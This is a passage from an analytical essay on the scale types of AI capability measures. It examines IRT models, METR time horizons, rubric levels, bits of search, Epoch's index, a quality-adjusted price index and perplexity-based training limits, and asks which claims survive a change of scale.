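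We calculate that if the rival model had never moved from its random starting values, its expected log-loss would be about 1.02, whatever the students' success rate. Its actual log-loss in its three worst courses was about 1.00, as we would expect if fitting had achieved very little there, though overfitting a small number of answers can also produce predictions this bad. The gap between the models was smallest in the courses where results varied least between repetitions. These courses probably have the most data, so starting values should matter least there.

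Later work confirms that β³-IRT is sensitive to its starting values. *β⁴-IRT* (Ferreira-Junior et al., 2023) reports a simulation with 1,000 test-takers and 1,000 items in which β³-IRT gave 109 items' discriminations the wrong sign. The β⁴-IRT model uses the same curve but estimates the sign and size of each discrimination separately. It got 77 signs wrong with random starting values, and none when it took its starting values from the responses and kept the signs fixed.

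Ferreira-Junior and colleagues also store each ability as an unbounded number and convert it with σ, which shows that the fitting depends little on a bounded scale. A fair rerun of the course experiment could convert the starting abilities in β³-IRT to log-odds for the rival model. A student who starts at 0.75 in β³-IRT would then start at 1.10 in the rival, and the two models would make identical predictions at the first step. The researchers would have to run both fits until they stopped improving, because equal steps on the two scales aren't equivalent. A step of 0.05 on the bounded scale changes the log-odds by 0.20 from 0.5 but by 0.75 from 0.9.

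Chen and colleagues also used β³-IRT to rate machine-learning classifiers by the probabilities they gave to the correct labels. On images of handwritten digits, the AdaBoost classifier had one of the highest accuracies, 77.5%, but the lowest ability, 0.49. It gave the correct label an average probability of only 56%. Ability can thus capture information that accuracy misses, but this experiment didn't compare β³-IRT with an unbounded model.

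Truong and colleagues used probabilities with an unbounded ability scale. They found that Beta-IRT needed far fewer language models for reliable calibration than a version that used right or wrong answers instead.

### A test on AI data

A more decisive test could follow the comparison of weak and strong models by Zhang and colleagues. An evaluator would calibrate a logistic model and a Cognitive Trait Model on the weaker half of a large set of AI models. Each stronger model would then answer 50 items, and both methods would use its answers to predict its known score on the full benchmark. The items should vary in steepness, since otherwise the two curves are relabellings of each other.

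The evaluator would also need to separate the effect of the curve from that of the prior by fitting each curve with several priors, including a narrow one, a wide one and one centred on recent models. Each prior should be converted so that it represents the same beliefs on both scales. Both fits should start from equivalent values and run until they stop improving. The comparison should include AIPW and the raw proportion correct as baselines, because a bounded model that beats only a badly chosen logistic model isn't much use.

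Suitable measures are the error in the predicted score, the log-loss on unseen items, and how often a 90% interval contains the true score. To check the code, the evaluator could fit β³-IRT's mean curve and the two-parameter logistic model to pass-or-fail results with matching priors. The two models should give identical predictions, so any difference would indicate a fault in the fitting.

If the Cognitive Trait Model predicted better under every prior, that would be evidence for the shape of its curves. But it wouldn't show that equal steps on its scale are equal amounts of capability, because accurate predictions can't determine the spacing of a scale.

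## Can a unit from outside the model give differences a size?

If accurate predictions can't determine the spacing of a capability scale, the tasks might. Some tasks differ in a demand that evaluators can measure without testing any AI system, such as a distance or the time a person needs. An agent's level is then usually the demand at which it succeeds half the time, so capability is measured in the same unit as the demand. Researchers have tried at least four units of this kind, and each needs an extra assumption before equal steps in demand count as equal steps in capability.

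| Unit | An agent's level | Assumption about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Metre | the distance at which it reaches half the rewards | every extra metre takes the same extra capability |
| Doubling of human working time | the length of task it completes half the time | every doubling takes the same extra capability |
| Rubric level | the level of demand it meets half the time | every level takes the same extra capability |
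| Bit | the search cost of problems it solves half the time | every doubling of the search takes the same extra capability |

### Metres

In Burden and colleagues' measurement layout, an agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres reaches rewards 20 metres away half the time. The ability stays at 20 metres if the assumed curve changes, because stretching the curve on either side of the 50% point does not move that point.

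Length is measured on a ratio scale, so an agent that reaches twice as far as another in metres also does so in feet. Saying that it is twice as good at navigating requires a further assumption about how ability relates to distance. Suppose three robots have levels of 10, 15 and 20 metres. The gaps in distance are equal, but the area within reach grows by about 390 square metres in the first step and 550 in the second. Someone who wants a robot to search a field could reasonably call the second step larger.

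The layout's formula also assumes how quickly success falls with each metre. For an unbiased agent and a reward straight ahead, navigation performance is σ(ability − distance), so a reward one metre beyond the agent's level gives a 27% chance of success. If we record the same distances in kilometres and keep the formula, the chance becomes 49.98%. The formula therefore needs a steepness parameter that changes with the unit, and we can only learn its value from test results.

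Even with the right steepness, the formula gives an extra metre the same effect on the log-odds at 2 metres as at 200. If success depended instead on the ratio of ability to distance, an agent with a level of 20 would do as well at 10 metres as an agent with a level of 2 would at 1 metre. Both formulas can give the two agents the same levels, but they differ in which metres have the same effect on success.

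### Hours of human work

METR measures a task by the time it takes a human expert. For most tasks, it hires professionals and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. It runs each agent six times per task and fits a logistic curve to the agent's success as task length increases. The agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is not the time the agent spends working, which is typically several times shorter.

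The best models' horizons have grown very fast, doubling every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) gave horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

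If we take a working week as 40 hours, the gap from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 7 hours and the gap from Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra is 28. The second gap is four times the first in hours but only 1.4 times in doublings. These figures are rough, partly because METR had added much longer tasks by November. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, which is wider than the 3 doublings from 5 hours to 40. Cotra attributes the width to the small number of very long tasks and to the model having nearly saturated the benchmark. The human times for long tasks are also more often guesses, so the unit is least certain in the range where the newest models fall.

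METR's method measures in doublings of human time because it assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, which is convenient for forecasting. But the straight line doesn't show that each doubling is an equal gain in capability, just as Ballou's rescaled test scores didn't show that pupils learn equal amounts every year.

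*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested METR's assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Fithian fitted a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons estimated with the flexible curve also predicted unseen results better.

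This is good evidence that equal ratios of human time are not equal steps in log-odds. A defender of the time unit could reply that there is no special reason to measure capability in log-odds, and that capability means the length of task an agent can do. But then an improvement that barely changes success rates could take an agent from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one and count as nearly four doublings.

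Tasks of the same length also differ widely in difficulty for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a task's difficulty for GPT-5 depended only on human time, it would have succeeded about half the time on nearly all these tasks.

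"Twice as long" is meaningful for time because minutes add up when a person does one task after another. METR deliberately doesn't add up task lengths this way. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them. That makes sense, but it means that METR's scale of task difficulty doesn't get its units from adding minutes.

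Zhou and colleagues also rate tasks by the logarithm of human time, which they call "volume", but they treat volume as extraneous to the abilities they want to measure. Ten simple additions take longer than one and give more chances for error, but they require no more mathematical reasoning.

The steepness of the curve matters too, because METR estimates it separately for each agent. Suppose one agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.5 with each doubling of task length. Another has a 50% horizon of 3 hours, and its log-odds fall by 1. Their 80% horizons are 35 and 69 minutes respectively, so the order reverses. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, but the size of a particular gap can still depend on the reliability level.

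Horizons also depend on the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published for their internal work. Estimates that use Epoch's index to extend METR's horizons to the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant factor of 33 would shift every model by about five doublings and leave the gaps between models unchanged. But Naam argues that the discrepancy is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that is right, one doubling on the benchmark corresponds to less than one doubling at work.

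### Rubric levels

Many demands, such as how much social understanding a question requires, have no natural unit. Zhou and colleagues rate them with written rubrics. Their battery, ADeLe, contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks. The language model GPT-4o rated every item on 18 scales from 0 (no demand) to 5+, using a description of each level and three example items.

To measure Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science, they kept the 3,785 items on which no other demand was rated higher than natural science, and fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each demand level. The curve crossed 50% at level 4.3, which is the model's ability score. The calculation uses no other AI system's results. The model's average accuracy on these items was 62%. If the test repeated the level-5 items 500 times, the average would drop below 40%, but the ability score would stay at 4.3 because the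 success rate at each level would be the same.

The zero is also easy to defend, since a logic puzzle may require no knowledge of chemistry. The equal spacing is harder to justify. Zhou and colleagues describe the scales as ratio scales, which would make a demand of 4 twice a demand of 2. The ratings are reproducible, as GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. But raters can agree about which questions belong at level 3 even if level 3 isn't halfway between levels 2 and 4.

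Predictive success has the same limitation. The demand ratings predicted results on new tasks and benchmarks better than methods based on text embeddings or fine-tuned language models, so the ratings contain useful information. But a predictor that uses only whether a demand is above or below some threshold, as a decision tree does, would predict just as well if we renumbered the levels as 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31.

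Prunty and colleagues used similar rubrics for their workplace profiles. They were guided by how many people could meet each demand, with most adults able to meet level 1 and only a small minority able to meet level 5. They don't claim that the levels match fixed shares of the population, and their calculations don't use such shares.

Even fixed shares wouldn't guarantee equal steps. If heights in a group follow a normal distribution, the cutoff for the tallest 1 in 100 is 1.04 standard deviations above the cutoff for the tallest 1 in 10, but the cutoff for the tallest 1 in 1,000 is only another 0.76 above that. Each tenfold step in rarity therefore covers a different number of centimetres, even though height is clearly a quantity.

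The spacing comes from a formula instead. An item at level d has a difficulty of e^(λd), with λ fixed at 1. For an item that makes a single demand, the log-odds of success are

α + log(capability) − λd

where α is an intercept. With λ = 1, each extra level lowers the log-odds by 1. That is a factual claim, and results could contradict it. In ADeLe, by contrast, each system's results determine how steep its curve is.

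The ratios between capabilities also depend on the choice of λ, which no results could test. If we halve λ, replace every capability by its square root, and double the weight on the difference between log-capability and λd, all the predictions stay the same. In action planning, for example, with λ = 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a log-capability of 4.25 and Gemini 3 Flash has 2.37, so Pro is 6.6 times as capable. With λ halved, Pro is 2.6 times as capable, but the gap is still 1.88 rubric levels.

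The overall height of a system's profile is uncertain for another reason. Adding 1 to every log-capability and subtracting 1 from the intercept α changes no prediction. Prunty and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated systems with known capabilities. When each system had its own intercept, the correlation between true and estimated overall levels was only 0.12. With one intercept for all the systems, it was 0.98. They therefore used a common intercept for the six real systems. This allows comparisons between systems, but a log-capability is then the level at which success is 50% only if the intercept is 0.

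Some estimates are also higher than the level of the hardest task. The six systems' average log-capability for semantic memory, or general knowledge, was 5.6, although no item in the battery reached level 5. A gap between two systems in that range depends more on the assumed curve than on tasks that either system found too hard.

### Bits of search

The most ambitious unit comes from the theory of computation. Hernández-Orallo built a test called C-test ONE, in which a system has to continue a sequence whose pattern it must work out. The difficulty of a sequence is the cost of finding a description that lets a *reference model*, a small language model, continue it correctly:

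difficulty = the minimum over p of [c(p) + log₂ τ(p)]

Here p is a hint or rule in ordinary words, and c(p) is −log₂ of the probability that the reference model gives to those words after reading the visible part of the sequence. τ(p) is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes to produce the continuation. A search that tries hints and rules systematically, starting with those that have the lowest c(p), needs at most about 2^c(p) × τ(p) steps. Taking the base-2 logarithm of this number gives the formula, so each extra bit doubles the number of steps.

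One sequence cycles through Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. The first 13 terms included only four tastes, and the reference model, Qwen3-14B, then wrongly went back to "sweet". The hint "5 basic tastes" corrected it. The hint contributes 31.6 bits, and the 1,184 tokens the model used add 10.2 bits. The difficulty is therefore 41.8 bits, or a search of about four trillion steps. This is an upper limit, since an untried hint might give a lower total.

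Twelve language models attempted the 51 sequences that Qwen3-14B could continue with a suitable description. The rank correlation between difficulty and performance was −0.79. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted logistic curve crosses 50%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this was 143 bits. For the ten models also in Epoch's index, the rank correlation between ability and the index was +0.76.

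These results support the order of the items and of the models, but they can't support the spacing, because rank correlations ignore it. They also provide little evidence about search cost in particular, because leaving out the term for tokens changes the first correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78, and the character length of a short description of the sequence gives −0.70.

### Does a ratio scale of difficulty make capability a ratio scale?

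Hernández-Orallo claims that ability, like difficulty, has a ratio scale, and checks this by changing the reference model. If bits form a ratio scale, abilities under two reference models should be proportional, as temperatures in kelvin and rankine are. The abilities were at least approximately proportional. Those under the weaker Qwen3-8B were 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, and adding an intercept to the fitted line hardly improved the fit.

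The check is useful because a scale with an arbitrary zero could have failed it, but it can't establish the spacing. If one set of abilities is 1.46 times another, the squares of the first are 2.13 times the squares of the second, so squared bits, or bits raised to any other power, would pass too.

The factor of 1.46 also means that what a bit represents depends on the reference model. A model with an ability of 100 bits under Qwen3-14B has about 146 under Qwen3-8B, and the extra 46 bits represent a search 70 trillion times as long. One more bit doubles the search only within a single reference model. The theory is of limited help because it only bounds the change in complexity from switching machines by a constant, which can be large.

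Reference models can disagree much more about the difficulty of single items. One sequence had a difficulty of 12 bits under Qwen3-14B and 103 under Phi-4-reasoning, another small model, while a different sequence had 66 and 8 bits respectively. The twelve models still ranked in nearly the same order of ability under all three reference models, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. On the 28 sequences that both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning could handle, each model's own difficulty scale predicted its successes better than the other model's scale did. Hernández-Orallo therefore excludes reference models from the ranking.

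Suppose we accept one reference model and treat difficulty in bits as a ratio scale. A 140-bit problem is then twice as difficult as a 70-bit problem, in the sense that the logarithm of the number of search steps is twice as large. If one agent solves 140-bit problems half the time and another solves 70-bit problems half the time, the first agent's level is twice the second's, but it doesn't follow that the first agent has twice the capability. Measured in search steps, which also have a true zero, its level is 2^70 times as high. Also, neither agent has to carry out the search that defines the difficulty, because an agent that already knows the pattern can just continue it.

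The published results hint at which steps matter. Under Qwen3-14B, Claude Haiku 4.5's fitted success rate falls from two thirds to one third between 69 and 105 bits, and GPT-5.6 Sol's does so between 129 and 190 bits. The second interval is wider, at 61 bits against 36, but in both cases the upper end is about 1.5 times the lower. An extra bit therefore seems to lower the stronger model's success rate less, while an equal percentage increase in bits seems to lower both models' rates by about the same amount. Part of this pattern may come from the fitting, which adds artificial data points that pull every curve towards full success at 0 bits. If the pattern holds up, equal steps in capability would correspond to equal percentage increases in bits, which are already a logarithmic measure of difficulty.

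### What would favour one unit over another

A unit would be preferable if equal steps in it had equal effects wherever evaluators measured them. If doublings of human time are the right steps, going from a 1-hour task to a 2-hour task should lower an agent's log-odds of success as much as going from 16 hours to 32. If hours are the right steps, adding 16 hours should lower the log-odds far more than adding one. This is the Rasch model's comparison with a harder task, improved because the evaluator knows, independently of the test results, how much longer the harder task is.

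A unit could pass by luck in one domain. A stricter test would fix the conversion from human time to difficulty on software tasks, then use it to predict results on other kinds of work and for agents released later, allowing at most a shift in the zero point for each domain. If a flexible curve like Fithian's predicts no better than a straight line across all the domains, the unit's spacing matches the log-odds. On METR's tasks the flexible curve predicted better, so neither hours nor doublings have passed so far.

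METR reports similar exponential trends in several domains, with very different horizons in each. That is encouraging for the time unit, but it doesn't show whether to measure differences in hours or doublings. Suppose three agents have horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours on software and 10, 40 and 160 minutes on legal research. In both domains, each gap is two doublings, and the second gap is four times the first in plain time, so the domains agree on either scale.

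Outcomes beyond the test would be stronger evidence. Hernández-Orallo suggests comparing ability in bits with the computing power used for training and answering. If each tenfold increase in computing power added the same number of bits for weak and strong models, and across developers, the bit would describe a regularity that nobody built into the test. Prunty and colleagues call for checking the workplace rubrics against human performance and the results of real deployments.

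Evaluators could also compare two units directly by giving the same agents both METR's tasks and C-test ONE. Human time and search effort have little in common, so it would be striking if each doubling of the horizon matched the same number of bits from the weakest agent to the strongest. The closest existing evidence is the ordinary correlation between ability in bits and Epoch's index. Unlike a rank correlation, it depends on spacing. It was +0.87, but with only ten models its 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.97, too wide to distinguish a straight line from a curve.

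## Which claims about AI systems survive a change of scale?

There is not yet an agreed unit for measuring differences in capability, but many claims about AI systems don't require one. Although some claims depend on more than the order of capability levels, those that depend only on order stay true, or stay false, under any increasing transformation of the scale.

| Claim | What it needs from the scale |
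|---|---|
| X is more capable than Y | order |
| X has passed a set limit | order |
| This year's median model is more capable than last year's | order |
| Developer Y reached developer X's level eight months later | order, plus release dates |
| X leads Y by more than Y leads Z | comparable differences |
| One group of systems has the higher average capability | comparable differences |
| Progress is constant, or has accelerated | comparable differences, plus release dates |
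| X is twice as capable as Y | comparable ratios and a true zero |

A capability limit must be converted when the scale changes. If a regulator sets one at log-odds of 2 on a reference task, the same limit in probabilities is 0.88, and exactly the same systems exceed it. A time lag between developers has a size, but it is measured in months, not in units of capability. To find the lag, we only need to know when each developer first reached the same level.

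Some claims from the lower rows survive in special cases. If one system is better than another on every capability, it has the higher average however we rescale each capability. If the best models didn't improve at all one year and did improve the next, progress sped up on any scale.

A ranking can still be wrong for other reasons, such as a test that was too short or a prior that pulled one system's estimate further than another's.

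### Steady, slowing or accelerating

Suppose a developer releases four models, one a year, whose log-odds of success on a reference task are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.23, 0.15, 0.07 |
| Odds | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 | 1.7, 4.7, 12.7 |

Progress is steady in log-odds, slows down in probability and accelerates in odds. Each model is better than the one before on all three scales, and the test results give no reason to prefer one scale over the others.

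A bounded scale can show acceleration too. If a job requires success on ten such tasks and the attempts are independent, the four models finish it with probabilities of 0.001, 0.04, 0.28 and 0.62, so the gains grow every year.

### Averaging over capabilities

Agent A has log-odds of 0 and 4 on reference tasks for two different capabilities. Agent B has 1.5 on both.

| Scale | A's results | A's average | B's results | B's average |
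|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 and 4 | 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability | 0.50 and 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.82 and 0.82 | 0.82 |

A's average is higher in log-odds but lower in probability. A leads on its stronger capability by 2.5 units in log-odds but only 0.16 in probability, and trails on its weaker one by 1.5 units in log-odds and 0.32 in probability.

Even if each capability had an interval scale, whether A or B has the higher average could still depend on the choice of units, because the two scales' units could be unrelated. If we multiply all the log-odds for A's weaker capability by 2, B's average rises to 2.25 and A's stays at 2. Any factor above 1.67 puts B ahead. An evaluator who averages over capabilities therefore also has to specify how much of one capability is equivalent to a given amount of the other.

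The average probability is at least easy to interpret, as the share of tasks an agent would complete if half the tasks needed one capability and half needed the other. If every task needed both, B would also do better, with a 67% chance of completing a task against 49% for A.

### Averaging ratings

Averages of judges' ratings have the same weakness. Suppose one system's three answers get 5, 5 and 1 out of 5, and another's get 4, 4 and 4. The second system has the higher average, 4 against 3.67. But if the judge reserves 5 for answers that are far better than a 4, we might relabel the top rating as 7. The first system then has the higher average, 5 against 4, although the order of the answers is the same.

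*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* warns that averaging ordinal ratings can reverse estimated effects, a point that comes from earlier work by Liddell and Kruschke. The paper's own experiments are about a different problem, biased AI judges. On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, for example, correcting for those biases changed the order of roughly one pair of systems in ten, but that figure doesn't measure the harm done by averaging ordinal ratings.

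The paper's remedy for ratings is a version of the Rasch model that lets the steps between adjacent ratings differ in size. The data then determine, in log-odds, how much harder it is to get a 5 than a 4. This removes the assumption that ratings are evenly spaced, but the model measures abilities in log-odds, and the spacing of that scale needs its own justification.

### Rates of progress on Epoch's index

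Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch AI, in its *Capabilities Index*, estimates about 0.6 units a year and compares a year's progress to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The yearly rates and the comparison with GPT-5 all assume that a unit represents the same difference in capability at every level, so they need an interval scale.

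Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress had changed by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The slope was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, a 1.95-fold increase. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an acceleration of 90% and notes a similar acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024. But if a unit above the April 2024 level represented about half as much capability as a unit below it, there would have been no acceleration.

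In simulations where progress was steady, the method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Ho and colleagues recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

They checked their results with different anchors, random selections of benchmarks and a longer period. Dropping benchmarks at random left the median rate at 0.54 units a year, and adding data from before 2023 gave an acceleration of about 1.7 times. All of these checks used the logistic formula, and they report no acceleration estimate for their version with straight lines and sharp corners.

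We can use their published numbers to try a few other scales. WinoGrande anchors their scale, so a model with capability C has an expected WinoGrande score of σ(C). They also found that the index predicts METR's time horizons fairly well if each unit multiplies the horizon by about 40. The table compares two claims on these and two other scales. For the change of pace, we assume the fitted lines start in January 2023 and reach GPT-5's capability of 2.65 in August 2025.

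| Scale | GPT-4 to GPT-5, divided by GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Yearly progress after April 2024, divided by before |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's original index | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Expected score on a benchmark with difficulty 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Expected score on WinoGrande | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Expected score on an equally easy benchmark with twice the slope | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Predicted time horizon in hours | 42 | 34 |

The acceleration holds on four of the five scales, though on WinoGrande it is small enough to be hard to detect, and it becomes a slowdown on the steep, easy benchmark. The best models had nearly saturated both easy benchmarks, so few people would choose either to measure frontier capability. On the harder benchmark, the acceleration is as large as on the index. The claim therefore holds up fairly well on the scales someone might want to use, but the figure of 1.95 is specific to one of them. When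 capability is measured in hours, any steady exponential growth counts as acceleration, so the last row adds little support.

The comparison of GPT models is less likely to survive a change of scale. Ho and colleagues note that many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the later step is larger on the index (0.99 units against 0.61). They suggest that there were more notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that sparse early data made the estimates unreliable. People may also space capabilities differently from the index. The two steps are almost equal on WinoGrande, so neither ranking of them has to be a mistake.

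*Over eight months of progress in two* makes a similar claim about a single model, using the index to argue that Anthropic made half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview. If a model trails the leaders, we can look up when they passed its level. There is no such date for a model that goes beyond them, so we have to estimate from the usual rate of progress, and the result depends on how the scale is spaced above the old record. We would need only the order of the models to say that Mythos Preview beat a particular earlier one.

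Ho and colleagues convert capability gaps to time to conclude that several leading developers are within a year of each other. The top ten models are within 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Release dates could support a similar conclusion without this conversion.

Forecasts also depend on the scale, since a straight line on one scale can become a curve on another. Ho and colleagues extend their line to about 4.4 units by October 2028. A forecaster can choose a scale because trends on it have continued in the past, without assuming that its units are equal amounts of capability. That choice can be tested. If Ho and colleagues' method had been used in September 2024, it would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

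Some rates can be estimated with hardly any assumption about spacing, such as how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched earlier ones, to within 0.3 units, with less training compute. The compute needed fell by a median of about 10 times a year, but individual estimates ranged from 2 to 400 times because there were so few models to compare. Their preferred estimate, 6 times a year, uses more data by assuming that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so it depends on the spacing. It is also very uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50.

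### A price index that uses a capability scale

An economic statistic can depend on the spacing even if it isn't defined in terms of differences in capability. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asks how fast the price of AI services is falling after adjusting for the models' rising quality. Following each model's price from month to month gives a fall of only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, or 0.07 in logarithms. That method misses most of the improvement, because better models usually enter the market at prices close to those of the models they surpass.

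Zhu therefore fitted an unbounded capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores and used it in a *hedonic* index, which compares prices at constant quality:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

The month effects track the price of a given level of capability. In Zhu's main estimate, that price fell by about 40% a year, or 0.51 in logarithms (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89). The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year on the same log scale, but the models' rising capability, multiplied by β, accounts for a fall of 0.58, which leaves a net fall of 0.51.

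How far the index falls depends on the spacing of the capabilities. For example, two models on sale in January have capabilities of 0 and 1 and log prices of 0 and 1. In February, a single model with a capability of 2 replaces them at a log price of 1. The straight line through January's prices gives a log price of 2 at that capability, so the index falls by 1. Squaring the capabilities or taking their square roots keeps the three models in the same order but changes this result. With squares, the new model is at 4 and the index falls by 3. With square roots, it is at 1.41 and the index falls by 0.41.

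Zhu provides unusually good evidence that this matters in practice. Ten benchmarks link older and newer models on the scale, and six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because answers had leaked into training data. When Zhu refitted the scale without those six, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.998, but the index fell more slowly.

| How Zhu treats uncertainty in capability | Yearly fall, all ten anchors | Yearly fall, without the six |
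|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's posterior | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Estimates shrunk towards a group average | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The models' average capability rose by about the same amount with either set of anchors, but β roughly halved in the bottom two rows. In the top row, its drop from 0.51 to 0.34 could be due to chance. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings doesn't justify claims about levels or increments.

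The choice of shrinkage target also affects the result. In the middle row, each estimate moves towards the average of the models that first appeared in the same month. Shrinking towards one average for all models instead gives a fall of 0.63 with all ten anchors, and shrinking towards a trend over time gives 0.79.

So the size of the price fall is meaningful only if equal differences in capability scores represent equal differences in capability, or at least if log prices follow a straight line on the capability scale used. Zhu tested different anchors, treatments of error and several technical settings, but not other increasing transformations of capability. The direction of the fall looks more secure than its size, because quality-adjusted prices fell faster than matched prices in all six cells of the table, although two of the six intervals include a fall of zero.

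Comparing the prices of equally capable models in different months requires only a ranking by capability, but the method also depends on the spacing between capability values. Zhu reports a similar measure, the lowest price among models above a fixed capability level, which fell by 0.46 a year for models above the January 2025 median and by 0.84 for those above the 75th percentile. These figures follow only the cheapest model above each level, so they can't replace an index for the whole market. Fitting a flexible curve between price and capability could also remove the dependence on spacing wherever older and newer models overlap in capability.

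### Perplexity as a limit

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed how developers might agree to slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist had already proposed *perplexity* as a yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Its logarithm is the *loss*.

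GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), models began to solve open mathematics problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

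A limit of this kind requires only that models can be ranked, even though "how much smarter" suggests a distance between them. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.14, so the same models are beyond the limit on either scale. Pachocki treats the two measures as equivalent, which is correct for this purpose.

Claims about pace require a scale on which equal differences represent equal gains. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of 0.91 for GPT-4 and a "steep acceleration" in 2026. The acceleration can be literally true as a claim about prediction, because the loss on a fixed text is proportional to the length to which the model could compress it, so equal drops in loss save equal amounts of space. But equal drops in loss aren't necessarily equal gains in capability. If they were, the gain from GPT-4 to the models that solved open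 problems would be a little under twice the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the loss figures can't confirm that.

Anthropic's reply raises a more serious difficulty for the limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The Rupture Brief gives one of Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) has another, in which the order reverses:

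| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, but o3 is more capable on the index. Changing the spacing of the losses can't make the two rankings agree, because every increasing transformation keeps the losses in the same order. Kaplan's comparison is therefore a more useful check on a limit than trying other spacings. If the index is right, a limit on loss alone would stop GPT-4.5 before o3. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

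Comparing developers is harder because each one measures loss on its own code, and oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not the levels. Even the slopes should be compared with care. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more *tokens*, the pieces that a model predicts one at a time, which lowers the loss per token. If company B's model splits the same text into 1.5 times as many tokens as company A's, a drop from 0.90 to 0.81 in A's loss per token is the same improvement as a drop from 0.60 to 0.54 in B's, but A's slope is 0.09 and B's is 0.06.

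In this example, percentage changes would agree, at 10% each, and so would losses per character of text. Neither measure would correct for different test texts, since some code is easier to predict than other code. A common limit would require a shared test text, or an outside evaluator who could run every model on the same text.

### What evaluators can report

The safest number to publish is a probability of success on a named task, with the number of attempts and the test conditions, though it covers only that task. Perrier notes that the tools of reliability engineering and quantitative risk analysis need variables with known scale types, and a failure probability meets that requirement. An operator can multiply a 5% chance of failure by the cost of a failure, but would first have to convert an ability of 2.94 into a probability.

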